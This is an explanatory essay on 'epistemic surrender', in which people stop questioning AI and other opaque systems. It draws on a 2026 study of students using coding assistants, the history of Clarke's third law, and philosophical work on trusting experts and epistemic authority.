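# Epistemic surrender: when people stop questioning technology they cannot understand

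## What epistemic surrender means and what Clarke wrote

Epistemic surrender means giving up on questioning what a system produces because the system seems too complex to challenge. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. The system can be anything whose workings a person cannot follow, but recent writing on the subject is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), especially chatbots and coding assistants that answer typed requests with fluent text or computer code. Writers on the subject often quote the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who remarked that any sufficiently advanced technology is "indistinguishable from magic", although he was not writing about trust.

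A group of Canadian students frankly described what surrender is like. In the autumn of 2025, teams of four or five at the University of Victoria spent a semester designing and building a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. Many had never used the programming language or tools the project required. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 of these students through surveys and focus groups. One student, identified as P22, said "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did" and asked why they would not just trust it. When the moderator asked what the students did with information from the AI they did not know how to validate, one said they would try to keep going. P22 answered "Cross your fingers", and four others nodded.

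P22's crossed fingers show that P22 knew the output might be wrong, yet P22 made no attempt to find out. P22 explained that nobody on the team felt qualified to argue with the AI, not that the AI had a good record. The definition of surrender therefore has two parts. A person stops questioning a system's outputs, and they stop because the system seems too complex for them to challenge. An onlooker can sometimes observe the first part, but the second is a person's private reason, and this causes most of the difficulty in studying surrender.

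The word "seems" also matters because the person may be wrong about what they can challenge. Even someone who is right about being outclassed need not give in. Another student in the study thought that the AI had "better knowledge than me" but repeatedly refused to make a change to the program that the AI kept recommending.

The case is an imperfect example of epistemic surrender. P22 spoke of the AI knowing more, which is also how people talk about a good doctor. Without the crossed fingers, it would be hard to tell whether the team had surrendered or sensibly deferred. The study also doesn't show how common surrender is. Cassee and colleagues arrived at the idea while reading the transcripts, never asked the students about it, and did not try to count how many had surrendered.

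They also did not call it epistemic surrender. The phrase is not a settled technical term, it has no clear originator, and several similar terms compete with it. The researchers Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, whatever the reason. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) attributes the surrender to software designed toremove every occasion to stop and think. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "epistemia" for a condition in which people mistake fluent answers for justified beliefs. Epistemic surrender is narrower than cognitive surrender because it covers only people who stop questioning a technology because they cannot understand it. A student who pastes in an AI answer out of boredom shows cognitive surrender but not epistemic surrender.

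### Clarke's third law

Many references wrongly date Clarke's remark about magic to 1962. That year he published *Profiles of the Future*, a book about the limits of the possible that had begun as a series of essays for *Playboy*. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, the chapter "Hazards of Prophecy: The Failure of Imagination" contained only one statement called Clarke's Law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible he is very probably wrong. In the same chapter Clarke observed that one finds the limits of the possible only by venturing past them, which the French translation later promoted to Clarke's Second Law. The chapter did not include the sentence about magic. The blog Why Evolution Is True (2014) reports that a quick read of the chapter in a library copy of the 1962 edition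 did not turn it up.

Clarke's third law appeared in *Science* on 19 January 1968, in a letter about flying saucers headed "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's". Clarke argued that travel between the stars would be fairly simple engineering within two or three centuries of mastering nuclear fusion, and that the real mystery was why no genuine UFOs had turned up. He may have used the line before. Mullins (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported a claim that it came from a 1967 speech, and Prucher, in the same discussion, pointed to a lecture of May 1967 that was printed in 1972. Mullins also found all three laws in *Time* magazine for 19 July 1968. Clarke added the third to his own book only in the 1973 revision, in a footnote saying that three laws had been good enough for Newton and that he would modestly stop there.

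The idea is older than Clarke's law. University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* traces it to the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who noted that uneducated people mistake many secrets of art and nature for magic. In Mark Twain's 1889 novel, a nineteenth-century engineer passes for a wizard at King Arthur's court, and L. Frank Baum's Wizard of Oz (1900) deceives people in the same way. An older version of Wikipedia's *Clarke's three laws* lists similar formulations by Charles Fort (1932), Agatha Christie (1933) and Leigh Brackett (1942). Clarke explains in his essay why his version, unlike Bacon's, is not limited to the uneducated.

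Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces the essay at length. In it, Clarke asks what the best minds of the past would make of modern machines. He wrote that Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would see how a diesel engine or a helicopter worked once they had got over the workmanship, but would be lost with a television set or a nuclear reactor because they lacked the concepts. He insisted that the difficulty was "not one of complexity". An early atomic bomb was two lumps of metal that came together suddenly, and few machines are simpler to describe. Clarke's subject therefore differs from epistemic surrender, in which users give up because the technology is too complex.

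Clarke also imagined a different reaction, disbelief rather than awe. He pictured someone telling a nineteenth-century scientist what two pieces of uranium 235 would do, and had the scientist reply, "That's magic, not science." The scientist means "magic" as an insult, and around 1890 he could have given excellent reasons for not believing the claim. He has only heard a description, and a working bomb would have been harder to dismiss. But the mistake that worried Clarke throughout the essay was experts rejecting what they cannot explain.

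The law is only that an observer, going by what they can see, cannot tell advanced technology from magic. It does not predict whether the observer will believe the device, obey it, test it or walk away, and the fiction that plays with the law includes all of these responses. Most characters in *Doctor Who*, as the Warwick page points out, shrug at the Time Lords' machines and go on regarding them as machines, so bafflement need not lead to submission. In Jack Vance's *The Languages of Pao* (1958), a caste of men with electronic implants exacts tribute from people who generally recognise the tricks as technology, which shows that people can submit without believing in magic.

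The law also gives people no reason to trust what they see, because a device that gives false answers can be as baffling as one that gives true answers.

Clarke came close to the subject of surrender once, in another chapter of *Profiles of the Future*. *Quotes* (2025), a collection of extracts, preserves long passages from that chapter. In it he complained that laymen have "an almost superstitious awe of mathematics", even though no equation can reach the truth from a false assumption. One of his examples was a Professor Bickerton, who in 1926 claimed to have proved that a rocket could not reach the Moon. He reasoned that a gramme of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gramme of nitroglycerine holds fewer than 1,500. Clarke's answer took no advanced mathematics. The fuel does not have to escape, because it can burn close to the ground as long as it passes its energy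 to the payload. A reader who could not have produced Bickerton's figures could still have questioned the assumption behind them, which is more or less the opposite of epistemic surrender.

### From bafflement to missed errors

American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) calls chatbots "magical in just this sense", meaning that the user speaks a wish and it comes true with no explanation of how. This is a reasonable application of Clarke, but it takes four linked steps to get from there to a failure of trust.

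1. The user cannot see how the output arises.
2. The user infers that they cannot judge the output.
3. The user stops looking for errors.
4. Errors pass.

The claim that a user cannot see how the output arises is a factual one about a particular person and system. Philosophers use the term epistemic opacity when the user does not know, or cannot follow, the steps that matter. The claim is easy to accept for chatbots because, according to the American Scientist article, even the engineers do not fully know what program their training process has produced.

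The inference that follows is much less secure. It fails logically because judging an output and following the process behind it are different abilities, and sometimes you can judge an output just by running the code. One of the Victoria students had a database request that kept failing because a time was in the wrong format. The first AI model proposed fix after fix. The student didn't know why the format was wrong and couldn't see the model's inner workings, but could tell that every fix was bad because the request kept failing. Whether people draw the inference anyway is an empirical question. So is the related question of whether people who see AI as magical are more willing to use it, which researchers have measured.

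It is also an empirical claim that people who think they cannot judge an output stop looking for errors and accept it. They might instead ask a teacher or decline to use it. Someone who really cannot judge an answer has as good a reason to say "I don't know" as to accept it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from an AI makes people less willing to say this, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. This is evidence that people accept answers when they might have suspended judgment, but not that they do so because they are in awe of the machine.

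The last link follows partly from logic, since if the outputs contain errors and nobody looks for them, some will get past the user. How many do, and how much harm they cause, are again empirical questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Errors that the user misses at first can still surface later. In the students' projects, unchecked output eventually caused trouble, and some students got stuck on bugs in code that they had produced with AI and did not understand.

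The weak points, then, are the two psychological steps in the middle. If half of all baffled users conclude that they cannot judge the output, and half of those stop examining it, only a quarter of baffled users have surrendered. Clarke's words are not evidence for either proportion.

### Other reasons for not checking

When a student copies a function from an AI assistant into a project without reading it, epistemic surrender is one of at least six possible explanations.

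The student may be deferring with good reason. Deference is adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, and it is justified when there are grounds for thinking the source reliable on that kind of question, such as a long record of functions that worked. Seeming superior is not enough to justify it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that AI systems will always look unquestionably superior, while a human expert's fallibility is easier to detect.

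The student may instead be offloading, which means handing a chosen task to a tool while keeping responsibility for the result. P43, another of the Victoria students, gave the AI only work that P43 already knew how to do, caught its mistakes and sent them back. If our student leaves this function unread because it will be tested later, that is also offloading, since the student can still challenge the output.

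Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It doesn't require feeling inferior. An expert who could have found an error in a minute may never look for it, because the aid has already supplied an answer. Complacency, by contrast, is monitoring a system less because one expects it to work. The student who told the focus group, in these or very similar words, "I probably don't register how often it is incorrect" sounds more complacent than intimidated.

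Haste can also look like epistemic surrender. One student in the same study preferred the AI to a teammate or a teaching assistant mainly because of "a huge time constraint". A hurried person knows how to check but has no time. Given a free afternoon, that person will start checking, while someone who has surrendered will not know where to begin. Teachers on the Victoria course nearly tested this by accident when they relaxed the deadlines halfway through, and one student reported relying on the AI a little less and doing some research instead. But the teachers also added a lecture and a lab on working with AI at about the same time, so the effects of time and knowledge can't be separated.

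In practice the causes mix, and several can affect a tired student with a deadline at once. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), summarising older research on automation, predicts that people will accept confident recommendations too readily and check less, especially under time pressure or mental load.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People's reasons for accepting or rejecting a system's output are hard to observe, so researchers count how often they do each. They measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that a user accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that the user rejects.

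Suppose that a system produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and that three people use it.

| User | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Total accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| Random rejecter | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100 | 100% | 0% |

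The perfect checker and the random rejecter each accept 90 outputs. The acceptance rate alone would make them look equally careful, even though the checker catches every error and the rejecter catches only one in ten. The two measures also have to be used together, because a user who rejected all 100 outputs would have an over-reliance of zero but would throw away 90 right answers, which is roughly the mistake Clarke's nineteenth-century scientist made.

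The user who accepts everything has not necessarily surrendered, even though this looks like the clearest case. This user may have read all 100 outputs carefully and missed ten subtle mistakes, which is a failure of skill rather than giving up. Or the user may have calculated that repairing errors later takes less time than checking for them. If each check takes six minutes, checking everything takes ten hours. If each error takes half an hour to repair later, ten errors take five hours, so accepting everything saves time. If each error takes two hours, the repairs take twenty hours and accepting everything no longer saves time. Surrender is the third possibility, and all three produce the same row in the table.

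According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a central obstacle to studying reliance on AI is that following the advice is usually rational. The experimenters therefore made the available advice usually wrong, so that sensible delegation to a reliable tool could not explain what people did. Other possible explanations remain, including haste, complacency and the persuasiveness of a fluent answer. To distinguish surrender from these, a researcher has to find out why people stopped asking questions.

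## The argument that incomprehensible machines end questioning

Clarke did not explain why a baffled person would stop asking questions, but other writers have tried to. Some say people stop believing that an explanation exists, some say machines leave no time for questions, and some say people are too impressed to ask.

### Believing that one could find out

In the lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1917) argued that people in a scientific age hardly know more about the conditions of their lives than people without modern science. Unless a streetcar passenger is a physicist, he said, he has no idea what sets the car in motion. He doesn't need to know, because he can count on how the car will behave. Weber also bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different answer if asked why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less.

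The passenger believes he could find out how the car works: "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". He therefore assumes that no mysterious forces drive it. Weber called this condition disenchantment. People no longer need magic to deal with the world because they think they could, in principle, master it by calculation. First Things' *Science, Disenchantment, Meaning* points out that this has less to do with believing that we have explained everything than with believing that we could.

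Ignorance alone does the passenger little harm. If the car starts to jerk, he can complain to the company without knowing any physics, because he assumes that the jerking has a cause and that an engineer can find it. If he then learns that the engineers cannot explain the motor either, he knows no less about motors than before, but he no longer knows whom to ask, and complaining begins to look pointless. Losing the belief that someone can find the answer matters more than ignorance because it leaves a person little reason to start looking.

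*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) argues that deep learning makes Weber's belief harder to hold. In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until its answers fit a collection of examples, rather than following rules that a person wrote. Campolo and Crawford, who study the social effects of AI, collected admissions from experts that they do not know why this works as well as it does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an interviewer that it was, to a large extent, "still a kind of magic". If experts cannot explain why it works, a layperson cannot find out by asking them.

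Weber was not warning about surrender, and he does not blame his passenger for never questioning the streetcar. The remark about economists also suggests that the belief is fairly sturdy. Experts could not agree on how money worked, but people did not conclude that prices were magic, and they kept complaining about them.

### Criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), thought people could lose control even of machines they were able to understand. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

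Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. A simple version gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. The version that interested Wiener also periodically reviewed its past games to work out which weights were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was markedly better than its programmer. The programmer had supplied the factors to weigh but not the winning strategy, and Wiener concluded that this kind of programming deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

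Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he warned that they might understand it too late. If a machine finishes an irreversible action in one minute and its operator needs an hour to work out what it is doing, the operator cannot object in time. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

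He also used stories about magic, but to make a different point from Clarke's. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and gives him £200 as consolation. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener observed that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's library for the counter-spell. The magic in these stories is dangerous because it carries out commands literally and is hard to stop. Wiener advised people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running to be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

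But nobody in these stories surrenders, and the apprentice is desperate to stop the broom. Wiener showed how a machine can make objections useless. Perhaps people whose objections always come too late eventually stop objecting, but he did not claim to have observed this. His argument also applies better to systems that act quickly than to those that leave people time to think. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) recalls that a "flash crash" set off by trading algorithms in 2010 wiped more than $1 trillion from the main US share indices for thirty-six minutes, which left little time for reflection. A student who gets a page of code from a chatbot has time to read it.

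Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a slower loss of control in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Many people write and patch a large program over many years. The early programmers leave, and eventually nobody understands the whole program. By then the organisation cannot do without the program, so it keeps acting on the results even though no one can state the rules behind them. No one can change the rules with much confidence either, because a change in one place may break something elsewhere.

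As an example of what can happen next, Zittrain describes a routine patch that the Royal Bank of Scotland applied to its transaction software in 2012. Millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he could not make bail. Customers noticed the failure immediately, but the bank took days to work out what had gone wrong. Weizenbaum's worry was worse in one respect, because a program that nobody understands can also be wrong without causing any obvious disruption.

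He concluded that people should keep some decisions away from computers. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on his book, lists legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. The slide uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, as an example of incomprehensibility, because you may know how the machine works without knowing why it made a particular move. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT thesis that lists Weizenbaum as a contributor, Ronni Rosenberg argued that the incomprehensibility of computer systems is strongly related to the necessity of trusting them. Having to trust a system is not quite surrender, though, since a customer who has no choice but to use the bank's software can still dispute a charge.

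One reviewer of Weizenbaum's book put more of the blame on poor managers (text reproduced in akito-fujita, 2023). The reviewer wrote that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. The reviewer admitted that programs were hard to understand and that managers had already abdicated some responsibility, but thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This is a good reply for programs that consist of rules, which someone can print out, but a weaker one for deep learning, where there may be no such list. American Scientist also warns that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand when it fails to work as intended.

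### Reading obscurity as depth

Wiener and Weizenbaum explain why people might be unable to question a machine. In *The Guru Effect*, the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber suggests why they might not want to, although he was writing about intellectuals, not machines. He observes that although obscure writing is normally a fault, readers of certain admired thinkers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

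Suppose a student cannot make sense of a passage in a book by a philosopher her teachers revere. If a stranger had written it, she would probably blame the writer. Because she trusts this author, she assumes that the passage is worth the effort and that the failure is hers. She then begins to take the difficulty as evidence that the thought is deep. She tells her friends that the book is profound, and they open it with even more trust than she had. Sperber argues that across a whole population this can become a runaway process in which people admire the author far too much.

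The effect depends on the student's initial trust. Without it, the same passage would look like nonsense. So obscurity can protect and enlarge authority that a source already has, but it does not create that authority.

Something similar may happen with machines. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so strange that a *Wired* reporter, who called it beautiful, wrote that no human would ever have made it. Lee said he was "speechless". Campolo and Crawford object to this sort of talk because AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond expert human play, and they do not regard that as genius. That is fair, but AlphaGo's win gave its admirers evidence of a kind that readers of an obscure philosopher usually lack.

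The guru effect fits chatbots less well, because they mostly write clear prose, even though how they produce it is obscure. A student who cannot follow code that a chatbot has written is in much the same position as Sperber's reader. The comparison fails when the chatbot gives the student a clear but false paragraph about the French Revolution, because the student understands all of it.

### Right answers without reasons

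More recent versions of the argument are about systems that usually get things right. Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer before they know why it works. Chemists discovered aspirin, his standard example, in 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil still told patients that its mechanism was unknown. Zittrain thinks machine learning will spread this pattern from medicine to almost everything. He quotes Clarke's third law in support and, like many others, cites it to a 1962 book that does not contain it.

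He argues that the debt is dangerous because users grow complacent when a system is consistently right. They build it into larger systems and dismiss the people who used to do the judging, and then nobody has an easy way to check whether the answers are still good. A system that works without a theory can also fail in ways that its users would not think to look for. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person would see no difference, and Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the recogniser labelled it a rifle from every angle. People get some warning when a theory stops working well, but not when they have only answers.

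Zittrain does not think people should refuse such answers. He says only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, and nobody needs to worry about the theory behind a pizza recipe. He proposes a "balance sheet" that would record where society relies on unexplained answers, and he wants academics to have access to the hidden data and algorithms behind the most widely used systems.

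Campolo and Crawford are more worried. They define "enchanted determinism" as a way of talking about deep learning that presents it as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect the truth about people's identities, emotions and character. Anyone who asks how the system reached its verdict is told that nobody can explain it, and anyone who doubts the verdict is told that the system is more accurate than humans. They argue that this way of talking puts the system above critical questioning and lets its makers escape responsibility.

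Campolo and Crawford's main example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. They took photographs from a US dating website, used a deep neural network to turn each face into 4,096 scores, and fitted a statistical model to predict sexual orientation from the scores. The model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski had trouble explaining the difference, but suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and that hormones before birth might be responsible. In Campolo and Crawford's view, the accuracy figures had taken the place of an explanation.

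In a talk in October 2019, the legal philosopher John Danaher drew on Clarke's law to predict that AI would bring a new era of superstition about technology. He compared workers who deal with opaque systems to the pigeons of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In the late 1940s Skinner fed pigeons at fixed intervals, whatever they did, and the birds took to rituals such as turning in circles, as if this brought the food. Danaher saw the same behaviour in people who follow dubious advice from websites on how to raise their credit scores. These people have many theories about the system, though bad ones, and keep trying to influence it, so they have not exactly surrendered.

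In *Artifictional Intelligence: Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers* (2018), the sociologist Harry Collins worried more about people surrendering to stupid computers than about computers becoming brilliant. He thought people would lose sight of how limited computers are, especially in understanding the social side of language. This kind of surrender comes from overrating the machine. Not understanding a machine may well encourage people to overrate it, but they can also overrate one they understand quite well.

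### The argument step by step

None of these writers states the whole argument, and some would reject parts of it. The strongest version combines their claims as follows.

1. People increasingly depend on systems whose outputs nobody can explain, or can explain only when it is too late.
2. People question an output only if they believe that someone could find out the reasons for it.
3. People who depend on unexplained systems lose that belief.
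4. Once they have lost it, they treat the system's reputation or past accuracy as reason enough to accept whatever it produces.
5. People who depend on such systems therefore stop questioning them, even when the outputs are wrong.

The claim about dependence is the best supported. Wiener and Weizenbaum gave good reasons for it before deep learning existed, and the experts whom Campolo and Crawford quote have strengthened it.

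The claim that people can question a system only if they believe its reasons can be discovered turns Weber's idea into a strict condition, and in that form it is false. Campolo and Crawford questioned Wang and Kosinski's study even though neither pair could say what the 4,096 scores meant. They pointed out that the study used only white faces, that it recognised only two genders and two orientations, and that beating a particular group of online workers is little evidence of what humans in general can do. They could make these criticisms without looking inside the network because they concern what went into the system and what its makers compared it with.

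An episode in Zittrain's chapter also shows that absurd outputs can persist even when the system producing them is easy to understand. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy on Amazon of an ordinary book about flies was listed at about $1.7 million. He watched the prices for some days and found that one seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other reset its price each day to 1.27059 times the first's. Multiplying the two gives about 1.268, so each round raised the prices by about 27%. Eisen worked out these simple rules from the prices alone, yet the price had passed a million dollars, presumably because neither seller was looking.

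A defender could instead make the weaker claim that people are less likely to question an output when they think they cannot discover the reasons for it. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how much less likely they are, which someone has to measure.

The claim that people lose Weber's belief has less support. The experts who call deep learning magic have mostly kept that belief. According to Campolo and Crawford, Russell, like many others, implies that a theoretical understanding is only a matter of time, and a whole field of researchers is now trying to explain what these systems do. Pharmacologists did not stop trying to explain aspirin either. Ordinary users may be more easily discouraged than experts, but none of these writers surveyed users about what they believed.

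People who have lost the belief may not fall back on trust, either. Psychology Today's *The Oracle Paradox*, a recent version of the argument, warns that when causes become unclear, people drift towards blind trust or conspiracy thinking. Conspiracy theorists have not stopped questioning the system. If confusion can lead to either response, it does not by itself explain why a particular person surrenders.

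Weizenbaum's own career also casts doubt on whether incomprehensibility is the cause. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a very simple program that held typed conversations. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and some people believed that it had solved the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum was shocked that they reacted this way to something so simple. A defender of the argument can answer that ELIZA's users did not know it was simple, and that surrender depends on how complex a system seems. This is reasonable, but people may instead be responding to a persona. ELIZA behaved like someone to talk to, and *The Limits of Computation* suggests that the ability to create personas probably led OpenAI to choose the chatbot format for ChatGPT.

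The most general objection is that these writers show that surrender can happen, but not how often it happens or that incomprehension causes it. Wiener reasoned from a checkers program and some fairy tales. Campolo and Crawford analysed how people talk about AI, including comparisons to magic, but did not measure how often, for example, a loan officer overrules a credit score. Zittrain's examples do not isolate the cause, because the systems are both hard to understand and usually right. Suppose an opaque system is right 95% of the time and a transparent one 80%, and users check the opaque one less. They may be in awe of it, or they may have noticed that it makes a quarter as many mistakes. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to test whether people question an opaque system less than a transparent one with the same record and reputation.

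## The argument that relying on what one cannot follow is reasonable

People who check an accurate system less often may be acting sensibly. Philosophers defended this kind of reliance long before chatbots existed, mostly when writing about trust in doctors and scientists.

### Believing experts one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine how to get the evidence for any one of them, but life was too short to get it for all.

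Hardwig argued that a patient can rationally believe a cardiologist's diagnosis if she has good reasons to think that the cardiologist has good reasons for it. She need not have done the tests, know how to do them, or be able to judge or even understand the results. If beliefs like hers were irrational, he pointed out, much of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational too, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

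Hardwig considered it a romantic ideal that a responsible patient should read up on the subject and think for herself. He thought that anyone who pursued this ideal everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. The patient may raise objections, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can judge whether they are good. She may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still looks good to her. Hardwig concluded that being rational sometimes means "passively and uncritically accepting what we are given to believe".

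Such deference resembles surrender, but Hardwig's patient first needs reasons to think that the cardiologist has made the relevant inquiries. She can get them by asking other doctors. She can refuse to defer on the grounds that the cardiologist is lying, covering for colleagues or hoping to profit from an operation. Hardwig thought such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgment where she can. If she has no way to find out who the experts are, she cannot rationally defer to anyone. P22, the Victoria student who crossed their fingers, gave no comparable reasons for relying on the AI.

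Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group knows them.

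Hardwig also held that a chain of people who trust each other must end with someone who has the evidence, because the case for a diagnosis gets no stronger when the patient learns that the cardiologist has evidence for it. A chatbot that correctly repeats the result of a drug trial can meet this condition, because the chain ends with the researchers who ran the trial. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) similarly describes the models behind chatbots as reliable carriers of information that people have already justified. But if a neural network detects tumours from patterns that no radiologist knows, nobody has the evidence in Hardwig's sense. The chain can then end only with someone who has evidence of how often the network is right.

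### Replacing one's own reasons

Hardwig said less about what patients should do with their own reasons once an expert has given an opinion. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argued that the authority's belief should replace those reasons. An epistemic authority is a source better placed than oneself to reach the truth on a question, and Zagzebski allows that it can be an object as well as a person. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, restates the thesis, which philosophers call preemption: an authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces one's other relevant reasons "and is not simply added to them".

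Suppose a patient thinks a mole is harmless because it has not changed in years, and a dermatologist thinks it is cancerous. If the patient preempts, she comes to believe that it is cancerous and gives no weight to the years without change. If the dermatologist had instead thought it harmless, the patient would still believe that it is, but only because the dermatologist did. In both cases she can still remember what she knows about the mole, but she no longer bases her belief on it.

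The patient uses her own judgment earlier, when she decides whom to believe. Zagzebski's test is whether the patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) defines conscientiousness as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. Because the patient makes this judgment herself, Zagzebski thinks that believing on authority is compatible with intellectual autonomy and even follows from it.

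Her central argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Jäger (2022) discusses it as the track-record argument in a handbook chapter that shares her book's title, *Epistemic Authority*. If the dermatologist is right about 90% of moles and the patient about 60%, the patient can raise her accuracy to 90% by always believing the dermatologist. If their mistakes are independent, the dermatologist is right in six out of seven disagreements about whether a mole is harmless. So when the patient sides with herself, she usually gives up a right answer for a wrong one. The argument works only if she cannot tell which disagreements the dermatologist has got wrong.

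Jäger thinks that a person can sometimes have good reasons that an authority has not considered, because authorities do not know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. The instructor had probably not considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

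In *Epistemic Authority*, a talk abstract, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of preemption against this kind of objection. They argue that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think the authority has already evaluated the layperson's evidence, and done it better. This is plausible when a dermatologist is looking at the same mole as the patient, but less so if the patient has forgotten to mention a drug she is taking.

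They also accept that laypeople can sometimes rely on their own observations. In an example Jäger discusses, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say that she may use this evidence because the astronomer no longer has special authority on the question. Jäger finds this odd because the astronomer would lose that authority even if the layperson saw the comet. But both sides agree that she may trust what she saw. Users of AI are often in her position, as was the Victoria student whose database request kept failing.

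Preemption also looks wasteful when the authority and the layperson agree. Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger reports, points out that two independent reasons can support a belief better than one, yet someone who preempts must set aside a good reason of her own. Defenders reply that the authority has probably taken that reason into account, so using it again would count it twice. Even if they are right, keeping it has a practical benefit, because a patient who kept her own reasons still has some basis for her belief if the dermatologist turns out to be a fraud.

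Jennifer Lackey objects that people can choose the wrong authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are the best guide to the truth, and preemption then leaves no room for correcting what the leaders teach. Jäger answers that this is a problem only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make them one. If an authority must really be better placed to know, the leaders do not qualify. He concedes that this requirement does not stop people from picking the wrong authorities, which is the difficulty that matters for someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

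Jäger's own objection is that people also want to understand things. Good teachers usually want students to see where their reasons go wrong and where they hold up, rather than discard them and adopt the teacher's conclusion. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), an earlier paper of his, calls Zagzebski's view a "Hobbesian approach" and contrasts it with a Socratic kind of authority that helps people think a question through. This is a good objection for a student who wants to learn programming, but a patient with chest pain may only want the right diagnosis.

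Some critics think preempting is never the right response. Moderate critics, including Jäger, allow it when a person is clueless and knows the authority is highly reliable.

### Opaque but reliable

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulation. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) distinguished ordinary epistemic opacity, in which a person does not know all the steps that matter, from essential opacity, in which human limits make it impossible to know them all. A climate simulation that performs trillions of calculations is essentially opaque even to the scientists who wrote it, because no one could go through all the steps in a lifetime.

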